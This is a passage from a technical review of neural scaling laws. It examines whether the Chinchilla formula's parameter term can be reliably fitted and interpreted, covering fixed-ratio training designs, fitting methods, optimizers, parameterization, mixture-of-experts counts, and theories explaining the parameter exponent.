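Including the floor in the formula doesn't guarantee that the data will determine it. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. They used 136 runs at ten levels of training compute. The best fit put the floor at zero, which can't be right, because even a perfect classifier would sometimes confuse one kind of jet with another. When they changed the fitting method or removed a random fifth of the runs, the floor ranged from 0 to about 0.2, with almost no change in the quality of the fit. Their largest models had losses of about 0.76,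 so the floor could make up anywhere from none to about a quarter of that loss. Changes in the floor were again offset by changes in the data exponent.

Uslu's team fitted the formula using only small runs, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. All five losses came within 1% of the prediction. A formula can therefore predict total loss accurately even if its floor is wrong.

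They do not require a well-determined parameter term either. The team reported that A and α were strongly correlated, and refits to random subsets of the runs mostly gave α between 0.14 and 0.29. The data did determine the size of the term for a model of 6.6 million parameters, at 0.057. Extrapolating from that value with α in this range gives a parameter term between 0.017 and 0.032 for their largest model, which had 397 million parameters.

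### Runs that share one ratio

Hoffmann's runs are well suited to separating the effects of parameters and data because they varied model size and the amount of text independently. Many later studies trained all their models at the same number of tokens per parameter, such as 20, because that is how developers plan real training runs. Kricheli and colleagues argue that a fixed ratio can make it impossible to tell A from B.

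Suppose that every run has D = kN, for some fixed ratio k. The formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(k^β × N^β)

Both shrinking terms now depend on N alone. If α and β are equal, they have the same shape, and they merge into one:

L = E + (A + Bk^(−α))/N^α

The runs can determine the combined coefficient A + Bk^(−α), but any A and B that give the same combination fit equally well.

For example, suppose both exponents are 1/3 and every run uses 27 tokens per parameter. The cube root of 27 is 3, so the combined coefficient is A + B/3. A fit with A = 300 and B = 600 and a fit with A = 100 and B = 1,200 both have a combined coefficient of 500. The table shows each fit's predictions for the reducible loss, written as parameter term plus data term.

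| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | A = 300, B = 600 | A = 100, B = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 27B | 27 | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 |
| 8B | 216B | 27 | 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |
| 64B | 1.7T | 27 | 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.125 | 0.025 + 0.10 = 0.125 |
| 1B | 1T | 1,000 | 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36 | 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 |
| 1B | 1B | 1 | 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90 | 0.10 + 1.20 = 1.30 |

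The two fits make identical predictions for models of any size trained at 27 tokens per parameter, but different predictions at any other ratio. One fit gives a parameter share of 60% and predicts that doubling the parameters of the 1-billion-parameter model, without adding any text, would lower its loss by 0.062 nats. The other gives a share of 20% and predicts a drop of 0.021 nats. Whether a model is capacity-bound depends on the size of this gain, which can't be measured from runs at 27 tokens per parameter alone, however many there are.

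In real fits the two exponents differ slightly, so the terms don't merge completely. When the ratio of data to parameters is fixed, the data term divided by the parameter term changes in proportion to N^(α−β). With Hoffmann's rounded exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, it changes by 32% as the models get a hundred times larger. With the refit's exponents, which are only 0.018 apart, it changes by 9%. The fit would have to detect this slow change from small differences in the total loss, and measurement noise can easily hide it.

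Kricheli's team measured the problem with the condition number, which compares how quickly a fit worsens when the constants change in the most sensitive direction with how quickly it worsens in the least sensitive one. When this number is high, some combination of the constants can change a lot with little effect on the fit. The team proved that when all models have the same ratio of data to parameters, the condition number for A and B grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. With Hoffmann's exponents and the 14 model sizes the team trained, it was between 1,000 and 10,000. The confidence interval for A was around 10,000 times as wide as the one for the combined coefficient.

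They conclude that claims such as "model size contributes X% and data Y% of the reducible loss" need runs that vary the ratio of parameters to data. The same requirement applies to an estimate of the parameter term's share of the loss.

### Which published designs pass

Kricheli's team also worked out how much variety is enough. Their test uses the ratios in a study's runs and an estimate of β. It takes k^(−β) for each ratio and calculates the variance of these values, then compares it with a threshold:

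(1 + the mean of k^(−2β))² / 100

The 100 is the highest condition number they were willing to accept for A and B. With β = 0.28 and two ratios, 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, the calculation is as follows:

1. 20^(−0.28) = 0.432 and 400^(−0.28) = 0.187.
2. With two values, the variance is the square of half their difference, which is 0.015.
3. The mean of their squares is 0.111, so the threshold is 1.111²/100 = 0.012.

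The variance is above the threshold, so the design passes. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail because their variance is only about half the threshold. The test is approximate, though. When the team calculated the exact condition number for those ratios with ten particular model sizes, it was 80, which is acceptable.

Of 206 candidate studies, 24 fitted a law in both N and D and had recoverable runs. Eleven of these passed the check for separating parameters from data, and 13 failed. Hoffmann's design passed, with a variance 5.6 times the threshold. Three of the failures used a single ratio of D to N. Two others used several ratios that were too close together, one with six between 10 and 60 and the other with four between 20 and 200.

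A law that fails the test can still be useful. Most of the failures missed the target condition number by less than a factor of four, which Kricheli's team describes as a weakly determined split rather than an unusable fit. A design can also pass and still leave the coefficients poorly determined, because the test considers only A and B and treats the exponents as known. Hoffmann's design passes, even though B has a standard error of 62% in the refit.

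### How much the design matters in practice

To see whether this affects predictions, Kricheli's team trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, on five collections of text. One design used twelve fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed ten model sizes with twelve dataset sizes, so the ratio varied freely. The team fitted four scaling laws to each design and compared their predictions for larger models that were in neither design.

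The fit from the fixed-ratio design explained 98.5% of the variance in loss on its own training runs, against 95.3% for the fit from the two-dimensional design. On the held-out models, the fixed-ratio fit explained 83.7% and the two-dimensional fit 93.2%. The two-dimensional fit had the lower prediction error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. But those comparisons reuse the same trained models with different starting points for the fitting program, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,500 independent experiments. The fixed ratios also covered a very narrow range.

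The two-dimensional design's advantage shrank when both designs had the same number of runs. For the Chinchilla formula, it did better 68.5% of the time on average, but only about half the time on two specialised collections, synthetic textbooks and scientific papers.

The result also didn't carry over clearly to larger models. The team reanalysed ten public releases of training losses, five of which together include 984 fully trained runs. Two-dimensional subsets of the runs beat fixed-ratio subsets of the same size in 47% of comparisons on those five releases and 50% on all ten. At 1 billion parameters and above, no subset from the five releases passed the team's test, so nobody has yet properly compared the designs at that scale.

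The mixed result may be partly because prediction error comes from both noise in the fitted constants and any failure of the formula to describe the true loss. A wider spread of ratios reduces the noise, but the error from the formula depends on where the runs are. A wide design can therefore add more error from the formula than it removes by determining the constants better.

A two-dimensional design doesn't ensure sensible constants either. In one fit to Wikipedia text, the fixed-ratio design implied that the compute-optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.36, and the two-dimensional design implied 0.68, which would lead to very different training plans. But the two-dimensional fit put the floor at exactly zero, the lowest value the program allowed, so its other constants are suspect too.

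Kricheli's mathematical argument is stronger than this experimental evidence. If all the runs use the same ratio of parameters to data and the exponents are nearly equal, the fit practically cannot separate the effect of parameters from that of data, whatever the size of the models. It is still unclear how often this spoils a forecast for a large model.

### What the more reassuring studies cover

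Schaeffer and colleagues counted parameters in three ways and found that the choice had little effect on the optimal ratio. None of the scaling law's five constants differed significantly between the three counts either, which is a reason to trust fits of this kind.

They then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor rescaled A but left α almost unchanged, so the parameter term stayed about the same as long as the reader used the same wrong count. Adding or subtracting a constant did more harm. Shifts of up to about 40 million parameters produced α values from 0.199 to 0.481 and E values from 1.565 to 1.897. The smallest model in the data had only 42 million parameters, so these shifts greatly changed the counts of the small models and hardly affected those of the large ones, which bent the curve.

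This kind of error happens in practice. Researchers differ on whether to count the embedding parameters, which store a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Schaeffer's team cites an earlier analysis in which including them raised α from 0.135 to 0.366.

The robustness study addresses the concern that Hoffmann's parameter counts were wrong. It doesn't address fixed-ratio designs, because it used Hoffmann's runs, whose ratios vary widely.

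In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) defended the three-term fit against a popular shortcut. Developers using the shortcut train several models of different sizes at the same compute, fit a parabola to their losses, and take its lowest point as the best model size. Czech's team found that the shortcut gave biased answers even on artificial data with no noise. Many developers prefer the shortcut because the three-term fit has a reputation for being numerically unstable.

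Fitting all five constants at once can be numerically difficult. On noise-free artificial data with α = 0.465 and β = 0.155, the search had a condition number of about 3.5 × 10^11. The two directions in which the error changed least were almost entirely changes in A and B. A fitting program can therefore make good progress on the exponents, then stop because the error is hardly changing, before A and B have converged.

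Czech's team avoids this with variable projection. For any fixed α and β, the formula is a weighted sum of 1, N^(−α) and D^(−β), with weights E, A and B, and ordinary least squares finds the best weights exactly. The program therefore has to search only over the two exponents. The method reduced the condition number from 3.5 × 10^11 to about 11 and recovered all five constants almost perfectly from noise-free data.

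The results were less precise when the team added noise. Across thousands of fits to artificial data with lopsided exponents and badly placed runs, the worst error in β/(α + β) was 716% for the parabola method, 44% for the three-term fit done as Hoffmann's paper describes, and 34% with variable projection. This comparison covered only the exponents, so it doesn't show how well noisy data determine A, E or the parameter term.

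The method keeps the search from ending too early, the problem that spoiled Hoffmann's original fit, but it cannot add information that the runs don't contain. In the fixed-ratio example above, N^(−1/3) is always exactly three times D^(−1/3), so infinitely many pairs of A and B achieve the lowest possible squared error, and the program would return one of them.

Both studies also assume that the three-term formula is right. Barkeshli's team refitted it to the same Chinchilla data and got A = 478 and α = 0.347, almost the same as Besiroglu's constants, but they argue that more flexible fits without the additive form describe the data better.

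### A checklist for a fitted law

Before calculating a parameter term from someone else's constants, a reader can go through these steps:

1. Find all five constants. A study that used the parabola method will give only the best split between N and D. It has no A or E, so no parameter term can come out of it.
2. Work out D/N for each run in the fit. If there is only one ratio, use the law to predict losses at that ratio and don't try to divide the loss into parameter and data terms. If there are several, apply the variance test above.
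3. Check that the fit includes a floor, and that the floor isn't at zero or another limit of the search. If it is, refit with a few plausible values of E and see how much the parameter term changes.
4. Look at the uncertainty in the exponents. The replication's 240 runs gave standard errors of about 0.02, so a similar study with much smaller ones may have a search that stopped early. Czech's team cites a survey of more than 50 papers, over half of which didn't fully describe how they did the fitting.
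5. Get the uncertainty of the parameter term itself, at the size of the model in question. The best way is to refit the law to resampled runs and calculate A/N^α each time. Combining the separate errors of A and α as if they were independent gives a range that is far too wide.
6. Find out which runs the researchers left out, and compare the fit with and without them. If the parameter term is stable and the share isn't, report only the term.
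7. Count parameters the way the researchers did, including or leaving out embeddings as they did.
8. See whether the researchers tested the law on models with different ratios from those in the fit. Accurate predictions for larger models at the same ratio would be just as good with the wrong A and B.

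## Checking what the parameter term measures besides capacity

Even when a set of training runs determines the parameter term precisely, the term may not measure capacity. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) repeats the usual explanation of the term, that a model with limited parameters cannot represent every pattern in language. This explanation describes the best possible transformer with N parameters, which nobody can train. Researchers can fit the term only to the final losses of real runs with one training recipe, so A/N^α includes every part of the loss that shrinks as N grows, whatever the cause.

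### Loss that comes from imperfect training

Training might leave a small model with a high loss even though better settings of its parameters exist. Barkeshli and colleagues think small models are often limited in this way, by learnability (whether training can find a good solution) rather than expressivity (whether the network could represent one). They conjecture that the power law in N might disappear if researchers could choose the best training algorithm and settings separately for each N. Their reason is that a single pass over a fixed amount of text also fixes the number of training steps, and a larger model reaches any given loss in fewer steps. Some of the benefit of extra parameters may therefore be that they make training easier.

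If training fails to use all of a small model's capacity, adding parameters would still lower its loss, as the formula predicts, even though the model isn't short of capacity.

Poor tuning can affect the term in the same way. The refit gives a parameter term of 0.796 nats at 100 million parameters and 0.160 at 10 billion. Suppose the researchers' learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the parameters, suited the smaller models but raised the loss of the 10-billion-parameter ones by 0.05 nats. Capacity would then account for only 0.110 nats at 10 billion, and its true exponent would be 0.43 instead of the fitted 0.35. At Chinchilla's size, capacity would account for 0.048 of the fitted term's 0.081 nats.

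Researchers try to prevent this by tuning each run, but full tuning is rarely practical. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, collected about 5,100 training logs from two open projects and trained a small language model to predict a run's final loss from its whole configuration, including the learning rate, batch size and optimizer. The Chinchilla formula makes the same prediction for every run with the same N and D. Their predictor's average error was over 40% lower than the formula's on one project's runs and over 20% lower on the other's. The comparison somewhat favors the predictor, because the logs came from sweeps that included bad settings and the formula is meant for well-tuned runs. Still, it shows that loss depends a good deal on settings other than N and D.

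A change in the training recipe can also help large models more than small ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. When they also trained the models to predict the next token from text with some tokens randomly masked, the loss fell by 0.006 nats for the smallest model and by about 0.03 for the two largest. Loss therefore fell faster as N grew, although the parameter counts and the text were the same.

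### Optimizers and parameterization

The optimizer is the algorithm that turns training errors into changes to the parameters. AdamW has been the standard choice for language models, and Muon is a newer alternative. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives separate constants for the Chinchilla formula, fitted to runs with each optimizer. The table applies these constants to a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

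| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter exponent α | 0.156 | 0.186 |
| Floor E (nats) | 1.732 | 1.806 |
| Parameter term (nats) | 0.854 | 0.688 |
| Data term (nats) | 0.357 | 0.431 |
| Predicted loss (nats) | 2.944 | 2.925 |

The models are the same size, and their predicted losses differ by 0.019 nats, but their parameter terms differ by 0.166. Some of the difference in the parameter terms probably isn't real. The floor is supposed to be the entropy of the text, which cannot depend on the optimizer, but it moved by 0.074 nats between the two fits. Changes in one fitted constant are probably offsetting changes in another, as they did in the refits of Hoffmann's data.

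Researchers disagree about whether a better optimizer changes the exponent or only the coefficient. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the conflicting evidence. One group found that Muon and similar optimizers trained models about 1.4 times as efficiently as AdamW, and another found that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute at large scale. A third found that the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) argues that most improvements to models and optimizers shift the loss without changing the exponent.

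The most direct evidence for that view is in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026). It fits loss against compute for three optimizers and finds almost the same exponent for each, about 0.05. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a target loss, which the paper treats as a difference in the coefficient. But the fitted law had no floor, and this omission lowers any fitted exponent, so the three optimizers could still have quite different values of α.

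*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) assumes that the exponents are the same for all optimizers. Its method fits them to runs with a reference optimizer, usually AdamW, and then refits only the scale factors for the others. This makes the fits more stable, but it cannot test the assumption. For a capacity argument, it makes little difference whether the exponents are the same, since a change in either A or α changes the parameter term even when the model's size stays the same.

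Parameterization, another part of the recipe, is the set of rules for choosing a network's initial weight sizes and each layer's learning rate based on the network's width (the length of the vector it keeps for each token). Under standard parameterization, the size of some weight updates changes with width, as *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) explains for networks used in particle physics. Some layers may then learn too fast or too slowly as the network gets wider.

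Maximal update parameterization (μP) is designed to prevent this. In the version in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), the variance of the initial weights and the learning rates shrink in proportion as the width grows beyond a base width of 128. This keeps the signals inside the network and the updates to its weights about the same size. Researchers can then tune the learning rate once on a small network and reuse it for larger ones, which saves a lot of compute in scaling studies.

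Barkeshli's team trained small transformers on educational web text under both schemes. The table shows the average parameter exponent over several dataset sizes.

| | Layers | Context length | Sequences per batch | Average α | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard parameterization | 2 | 100 tokens | 512 | 0.354 | 0.058 |
| μP | 2 | 50 tokens | 100 | 0.501 | 0.125 |
| μP | 4 | 50 tokens | 100 | 0.506 | 0.148 |

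Doubling the parameters removes 22% of the parameter term if the exponent is 0.354 and 29% if it is 0.501. The higher exponent would also change how developers should divide compute between parameters and tokens. Under μP, the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42 and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.58, so the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters would rise with compute.

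Barkeshli's team acknowledge that the comparison is preliminary. The runs also differed in batch size and in context length, the number of earlier tokens the model can use, so the gap in α may not come from the parameterization alone. The gap is 0.147, and under μP the exponent varied by almost that much from one dataset size to another. Dey and colleagues had earlier found that μP improved the loss by only about 1% at a fixed number of tokens per parameter.

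If the effect does hold up, it will be hard to reconcile with reading the parameter term as a measure of capacity. Parameterization sets the initial weights and how fast each layer's weights change, but it doesn't alter the architecture, so a transformer with a given number of parameters can represent the same functions under both schemes. A difference in α between them would have to come from how well training uses the parameters.

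### Which parameters count as N

When models are small, N depends heavily on whether it includes the embedding parameters, one vector per token in the vocabulary. Barkeshli's team trained two-layer transformers with widths from 64 to 2,048. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the narrowest model has about 3.2 million embedding parameters and, on a typical design, only about 0.1 million others. The widest has about 100 million of each. From the narrowest to the widest, the total count therefore grows about 60-fold, while the non-embedding count grows about 1,000-fold.

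Counting embeddings in N or leaving them out doesn't change the measured losses, but it does change the fitted exponents. When the team included embeddings, the compute-optimal numbers of parameters and tokens grew at nearly the same rate, close to Hoffmann's result. When they left embeddings out, the best N grew as compute to the power 0.742 and the best D as compute to the power 0.386, near the 0.73 and 0.27 that Kaplan and colleagues found. The agreement is only approximate, since the two exponents should add up to about 1 and these add up to 1.13.

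Barkeshli's team reproduced most of the disagreement between the two famous laws this way, without changing the learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann's team had blamed. They suggest that schedules may matter more for deeper models. A change in bookkeeping was enough to shift the recommendation from increasing parameters and data equally to mostly increasing parameters.

Both conventions are still in use. Hoffmann's constants apply to total parameter counts. Li and colleagues, whose large study is discussed below, leave embeddings out of the count, as do Zhang and colleagues.

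The problem is harder for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many alternative blocks called experts. Kimi K2's parameter term depended heavily on whether N was its total or active parameter count. Researchers who fitted scaling laws directly to mixture-of-experts models have chosen different counts.

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fits a law to over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. For any fixed number of experts, the law has the Chinchilla form with active parameters as N, but A, α, B and β all change with the number of experts. For a budget of 10^22 operations, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 88.6 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 136.9 billion tokens. So this law doesn't support using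 Kimi K2's active parameter count with constants fitted to dense models.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, chose total parameters as N. In their law, active parameters determine the training compute and also affect the predicted loss through two further terms. Their sweep reached 79 billion total parameters. With the symbols changed to match the Chinchilla formula, the law is

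L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ × G^η)

Here N is the total number of parameters, S is the fraction of them that a given token doesn't use, and G measures how finely the designers have split the experts. The last two terms are the loss added by leaving parameters idle. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) had proposed a similar law without G.

The team calls A/N^α the capacity term, but the number of active parameters matters nearly as much as the total number. The table uses their constants, with G = 4, to compare three designs within the range of sizes they trained. It leaves out the floor and the data term, which are the same for all three.

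| Total parameters | Active parameters | Predicted loss from the other terms (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.25 billion | 1.103 |
| 5 billion | 2.5 billion | 1.020 |
| 50 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.921 |

Increasing active parameters tenfold lowers the loss by 0.083 nats, and increasing total parameters tenfold lowers it by another 0.099. A scaling law with a single parameter count N can't capture both effects. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) found that using both counts gave the best fit, explaining 98.8% of the variance, but the two counts are so closely correlated that their separate coefficients are unreliable.

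Sarkar's law has the same weakness. It predicted the losses of large held-out models to within about 0.008 nats, but the team marks A and α, along with most of the other constants, as not separately determined by the data. The fitted α of 0.105 would therefore be a poor basis for any claim about a mixture-of-experts model's capacity.

### Whether parameters and data contribute separately

The Chinchilla formula adds the parameter term to the data term, so it predicts that doubling a given model's parameters will reduce loss by the same amount however much text the model trained on.

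Barkeshli's team tested this assumption on the Chinchilla data by fitting a separate curve of loss against tokens for each model size. If the formula were right, all the curves would have the same exponent β. Most of the fitted exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. The separate curves had a typical error of about 0.009 nats, compared with 0.022 for the single formula. This alone is weak evidence against the single formula, because a fit with many more constants will match its own data better.

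They also ran a fairer test, predicting 20% of the runs from the other 80% across 20 random splits. A small neural network and a kernel regression, which predicts each loss from those of similar runs, both had almost half the squared error of the Chinchilla formula. These methods don't assume that the effects of parameters and data add together, but they also don't produce a parameter term.

In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for an interaction on a much larger scale, training about 1,000 models on a grid of sizes and token counts. They calculated how much each model's loss fell when the tokens increased by a factor of √2. Under the Chinchilla formula, this drop depends only on D, because subtracting the two losses cancels the floor and the parameter term. The measured drop also varied systematically with N.

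Their law, Farseer, lets the data term's coefficient and exponent both depend on the parameter count N. With its published constants, the data exponent is about 0.36 for a model with 500 million parameters and 0.22 for one with 5 billion. The next table shows how this affects the gain from moving to the larger model. The loss is in bits per character, the unit the team used, and the values are approximate because the constants are rounded.

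| Training tokens | Loss reduction from ten times the parameters (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.06 |
| 100 billion | 0.07 |
| 1 trillion | 0.09 |
| Unlimited | 0.13 |

With the Chinchilla formula, every row would be the same. If Farseer is right, a heavily trained model such as Llama 3 70B would gain more from extra parameters than the Chinchilla model would.

Farseer also predicted losses well outside its fitted range. Its average error on a set of larger or off-grid runs, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. It has nine constants to the Chinchilla formula's five, but extra constants alone don't usually help a law extrapolate. However, Farseer merges the floor and the effect of model size into one function, which falls towards zero as N grows. Without a separate floor, it can't be used to work out how much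 of a model's loss is due to its limited size.

Xu's team found a similar interaction when models train on the same text repeatedly, as they must when developers run short of new text. It trained models of five sizes on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens, tuning the number of passes, the learning rate and the regularization for each combination. The gap in loss between the smaller and larger datasets grew with model size. A small model can't make full use of even the smaller dataset, so extra text helps it less.

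Their alternative, SoftQ, replaces the two separate terms with a single one:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of unique tokens, and ρ sets how sharply the model shifts from being limited by parameters to being limited by data. When the data part inside the brackets is much larger than the parameter part, adding parameters hardly changes the loss. With unlimited data, the formula reduces to a floor plus a power law in N.

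SoftQ and the Chinchilla formula each have five constants, so extra flexibility doesn't explain SoftQ's better fit. SoftQ's typical error on the 20 combinations was 0.008 nats, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla formula. When the team fitted both formulas to the three smaller datasets and predicted the losses for the largest, the errors were 0.006 and 0.031 respectively. SoftQ was also more accurate on an independent set of runs. But the team's largest model had 1.4 billion parameters and its largest dataset had 400 million unique tokens, so it is unclear whether the formula would suit a large model that sees nearly all its text only once.

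The best argument for the Chinchilla formula is that it still gives a reasonable split of compute between parameters and tokens. Barkeshli's team used their neural network to find the best split in the Chinchilla data. The best parameter count N grew as compute to the power 0.48 and the best token count D as compute to the power 0.50, while the formula gave 0.51 and 0.49. The best split depends on how the gains from parameters and tokens compare near the optimum, where Hoffmann's design had plenty of runs. The formula can get that comparison about right and still be wrong about the gain from parameters for a model far from the optimum. Li's team disputes even the formula's split at larger scales, where Farseer predicts that the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising.

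### Why the term describes only pretraining

All of these laws predict the loss at the end of pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Even at that stage, loss is an uneven guide to ability. The masked-text method lowered the loss of Xu's largest model from 3.347 to 3.317. The model's accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which random guessing scores 50%. Its scores on most of the other tests changed by two points or less, and two fell slightly.

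Developers usually train a model further before releasing it. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so the formula gives the same parameter term before and after. A model can also get better at producing high-scoring answers while getting worse at predicting ordinary text. The constants A and α come from runs that stopped before this stage, so they don't show which procedures reinforcement learning strengthens or whether parameters are scarce for the tasks it rewards.

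## Reading the parameter exponent

The fitted parameter exponent α does not by itself show what kind of shortage a model has. Several theories derive α from assumptions about what a small model fails to learn. Those assumptions differ, but most of the theories can produce the exponent that researchers measure for language.

### How long a shortage lasts

Multiplying the parameters by g multiplies the parameter term by g^(−α), so the benefit of a bigger model depends heavily on α. The second row of the table uses the value of α from Besiroglu's refit.

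| α | Parameters needed to halve the term | Removed by doubling N | Left after 10 times the parameters | Left after 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 times | 13% | 63% | 40% |
| 0.348 | 7.3 times | 21% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 29% | 32% | 10% |
| 1 | 2 times | 50% | 10% | 1% |

With an exponent of 0.348, a model 100 times the size of Chinchilla would still have a parameter term of 0.016 nats, a fifth of Chinchilla's. If the exponent were 1, doubling Chinchilla's size would lower the loss by 0.040 nats instead of 0.0175, and the model 100 times larger would have almost nothing left to gain from adding parameters.

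When the parameter exponent is small, the loss due to limited capacity falls slowly, through many small gains. At an exponent of 0.348, each doubling of the parameter count lowers the loss by 79% as much as the previous doubling did. For a parameter term of a given size, a smaller exponent also means a smaller gain from the next doubling, which makes it harder to call the model capacity-bound.

A large parameter exponent can change the diagnosis of a plateau. In *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 22 runs of transformers that generate measurements of gene activity in single cells, and got α ≈ 0.81. Three other groups had found that such models stopped improving well short of the largest scales, and blamed a lack of variety in the data. Sharipov and colleagues suggest a capacity bottleneck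 instead, because the formula predicts a plateau once the data term falls below the parameter term.

Their own constants make that doubtful for large models. The parameter term falls from about 0.23 nats for their smallest model (1.3 million parameters) to 0.008 for their largest (84 million). At 1 billion parameters it would be 0.001, compared with a data term of 0.057 for the largest dataset in the fit. One of the groups that blamed the data had trained models with up to 3.1 billion parameters. That group used a different architecture and different tokens, so the constants may not carry over, but with an exponent this high, a shortage of parameters should disappear quickly as models grow.

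### Finer distinctions between similar inputs

The oldest of the main explanations is geometric. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a network places its inputs on a data manifold, a surface with d dimensions on which similar inputs lie close together. The network then divides this surface into small cells and makes a simple prediction in each. The derivation has four steps:

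1. If the cells have side length r, it takes about r^(−d) of them to cover the surface. Each needs its own parameters, so N is proportional to r^(−d).
2. Networks with ReLU units, a common kind of artificial neuron, compute functions made of flat pieces. A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to r².
3. Cross-entropy loss rises above its floor with the square of the error in the probabilities, so the excess loss is proportional to r⁴.
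4. Since r is proportional to N^(−1/d), the excess loss is proportional to N^(−4/d), which gives α = 4/d.

On a surface with eight dimensions, for example, halving the side of every cell takes 256 times as many parameters and divides the excess loss by 16, which gives an exponent of 0.5. In this account, a small model covers all its material but treats slightly different inputs as the same.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They then estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' final layer. The estimates agreed well with 4/α. An estimate from a small image classifier also agreed.

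For language, the dimension implied by the exponent does not match the estimated dimension. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but the estimate for GPT-2 was over 90 in every layer except the first. The estimation method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions and usually gives too low a figure, so the true number may be higher. Besiroglu's exponent of 0.348, which comes from a fit with a floor, makes the disagreement worse because it implies only about 11.5 dimensions (4/0.348).

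The derivation assumes that the function the network has to learn is no simpler than a typical smooth function with d inputs. If that function is simpler, the loss can fall faster, so 4/d is only a lower limit on α. With d above 90, that limit is below 0.045, which hardly constrains the exponent of a language model. Barkeshli and colleagues also point out that text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious data manifold.

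### Rare skills and weak signals

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. A quantum can be a stored fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and an ideally trained model learns the most useful ones first.

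One derivation of the parameter term assumes that the k-th most useful skill applies to a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, C. A model with N parameters then has room for the N/C most useful skills. It gets wrong the predictions that need any other skill, and their total share is proportional to (N/C)^(−α). If each wrong prediction adds the same extra loss, the total extra loss is also proportional to (N/C)^(−α), which is the parameter term.

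For example, suppose that α is 0.4 and each skill takes 1,000 parameters.

| Parameters | Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 5.1% |
| 2 million | 2,000 | 3.9% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.3% |

The most useful skill applies to 32% of predictions, and the thousand most useful together cover about 95%. The next thousand take as many parameters and cover another 1.2%. The exponent is small because the model has already learned the skills that matter most, and the many that remain are seldom needed.

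Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one the network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. They set the subtask frequencies to follow the power law with α = 0.4. Each subtask's loss dropped suddenly once the network was large enough, but the average over all 500 fell smoothly, roughly as predicted.

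The evidence from language models is much weaker. The team took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters each prediction depended on, treating each group as a skill. The group sizes fell roughly as rank to the power −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, based on the exponent of 0.083 the team had measured for the Pythia models. They put the uncertainty in the −1.24 at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with any α between about 0.04 and 0.44. That range includes both Kaplan's exponent and Besiroglu's, so the test broadly supports the theory but doesn't narrow down α.

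The theory also predicts the exponent of the data term. A rare skill needs more text before a model has seen enough examples of it, which gives β = α/(1 + α). With α at 0.348, β should be 0.26, but the refit gives 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The gap is smaller for Hoffmann's unrounded constants, where the predicted β is 0.25 and the fitted value is 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise notes that the theory predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It also points out that the predicted parameter exponent is zero if the k-th skill's frequency falls as 1/k, roughly as word frequencies do. For the theory to predict 0.35, skill frequencies would have to fall more steeply than word frequencies.

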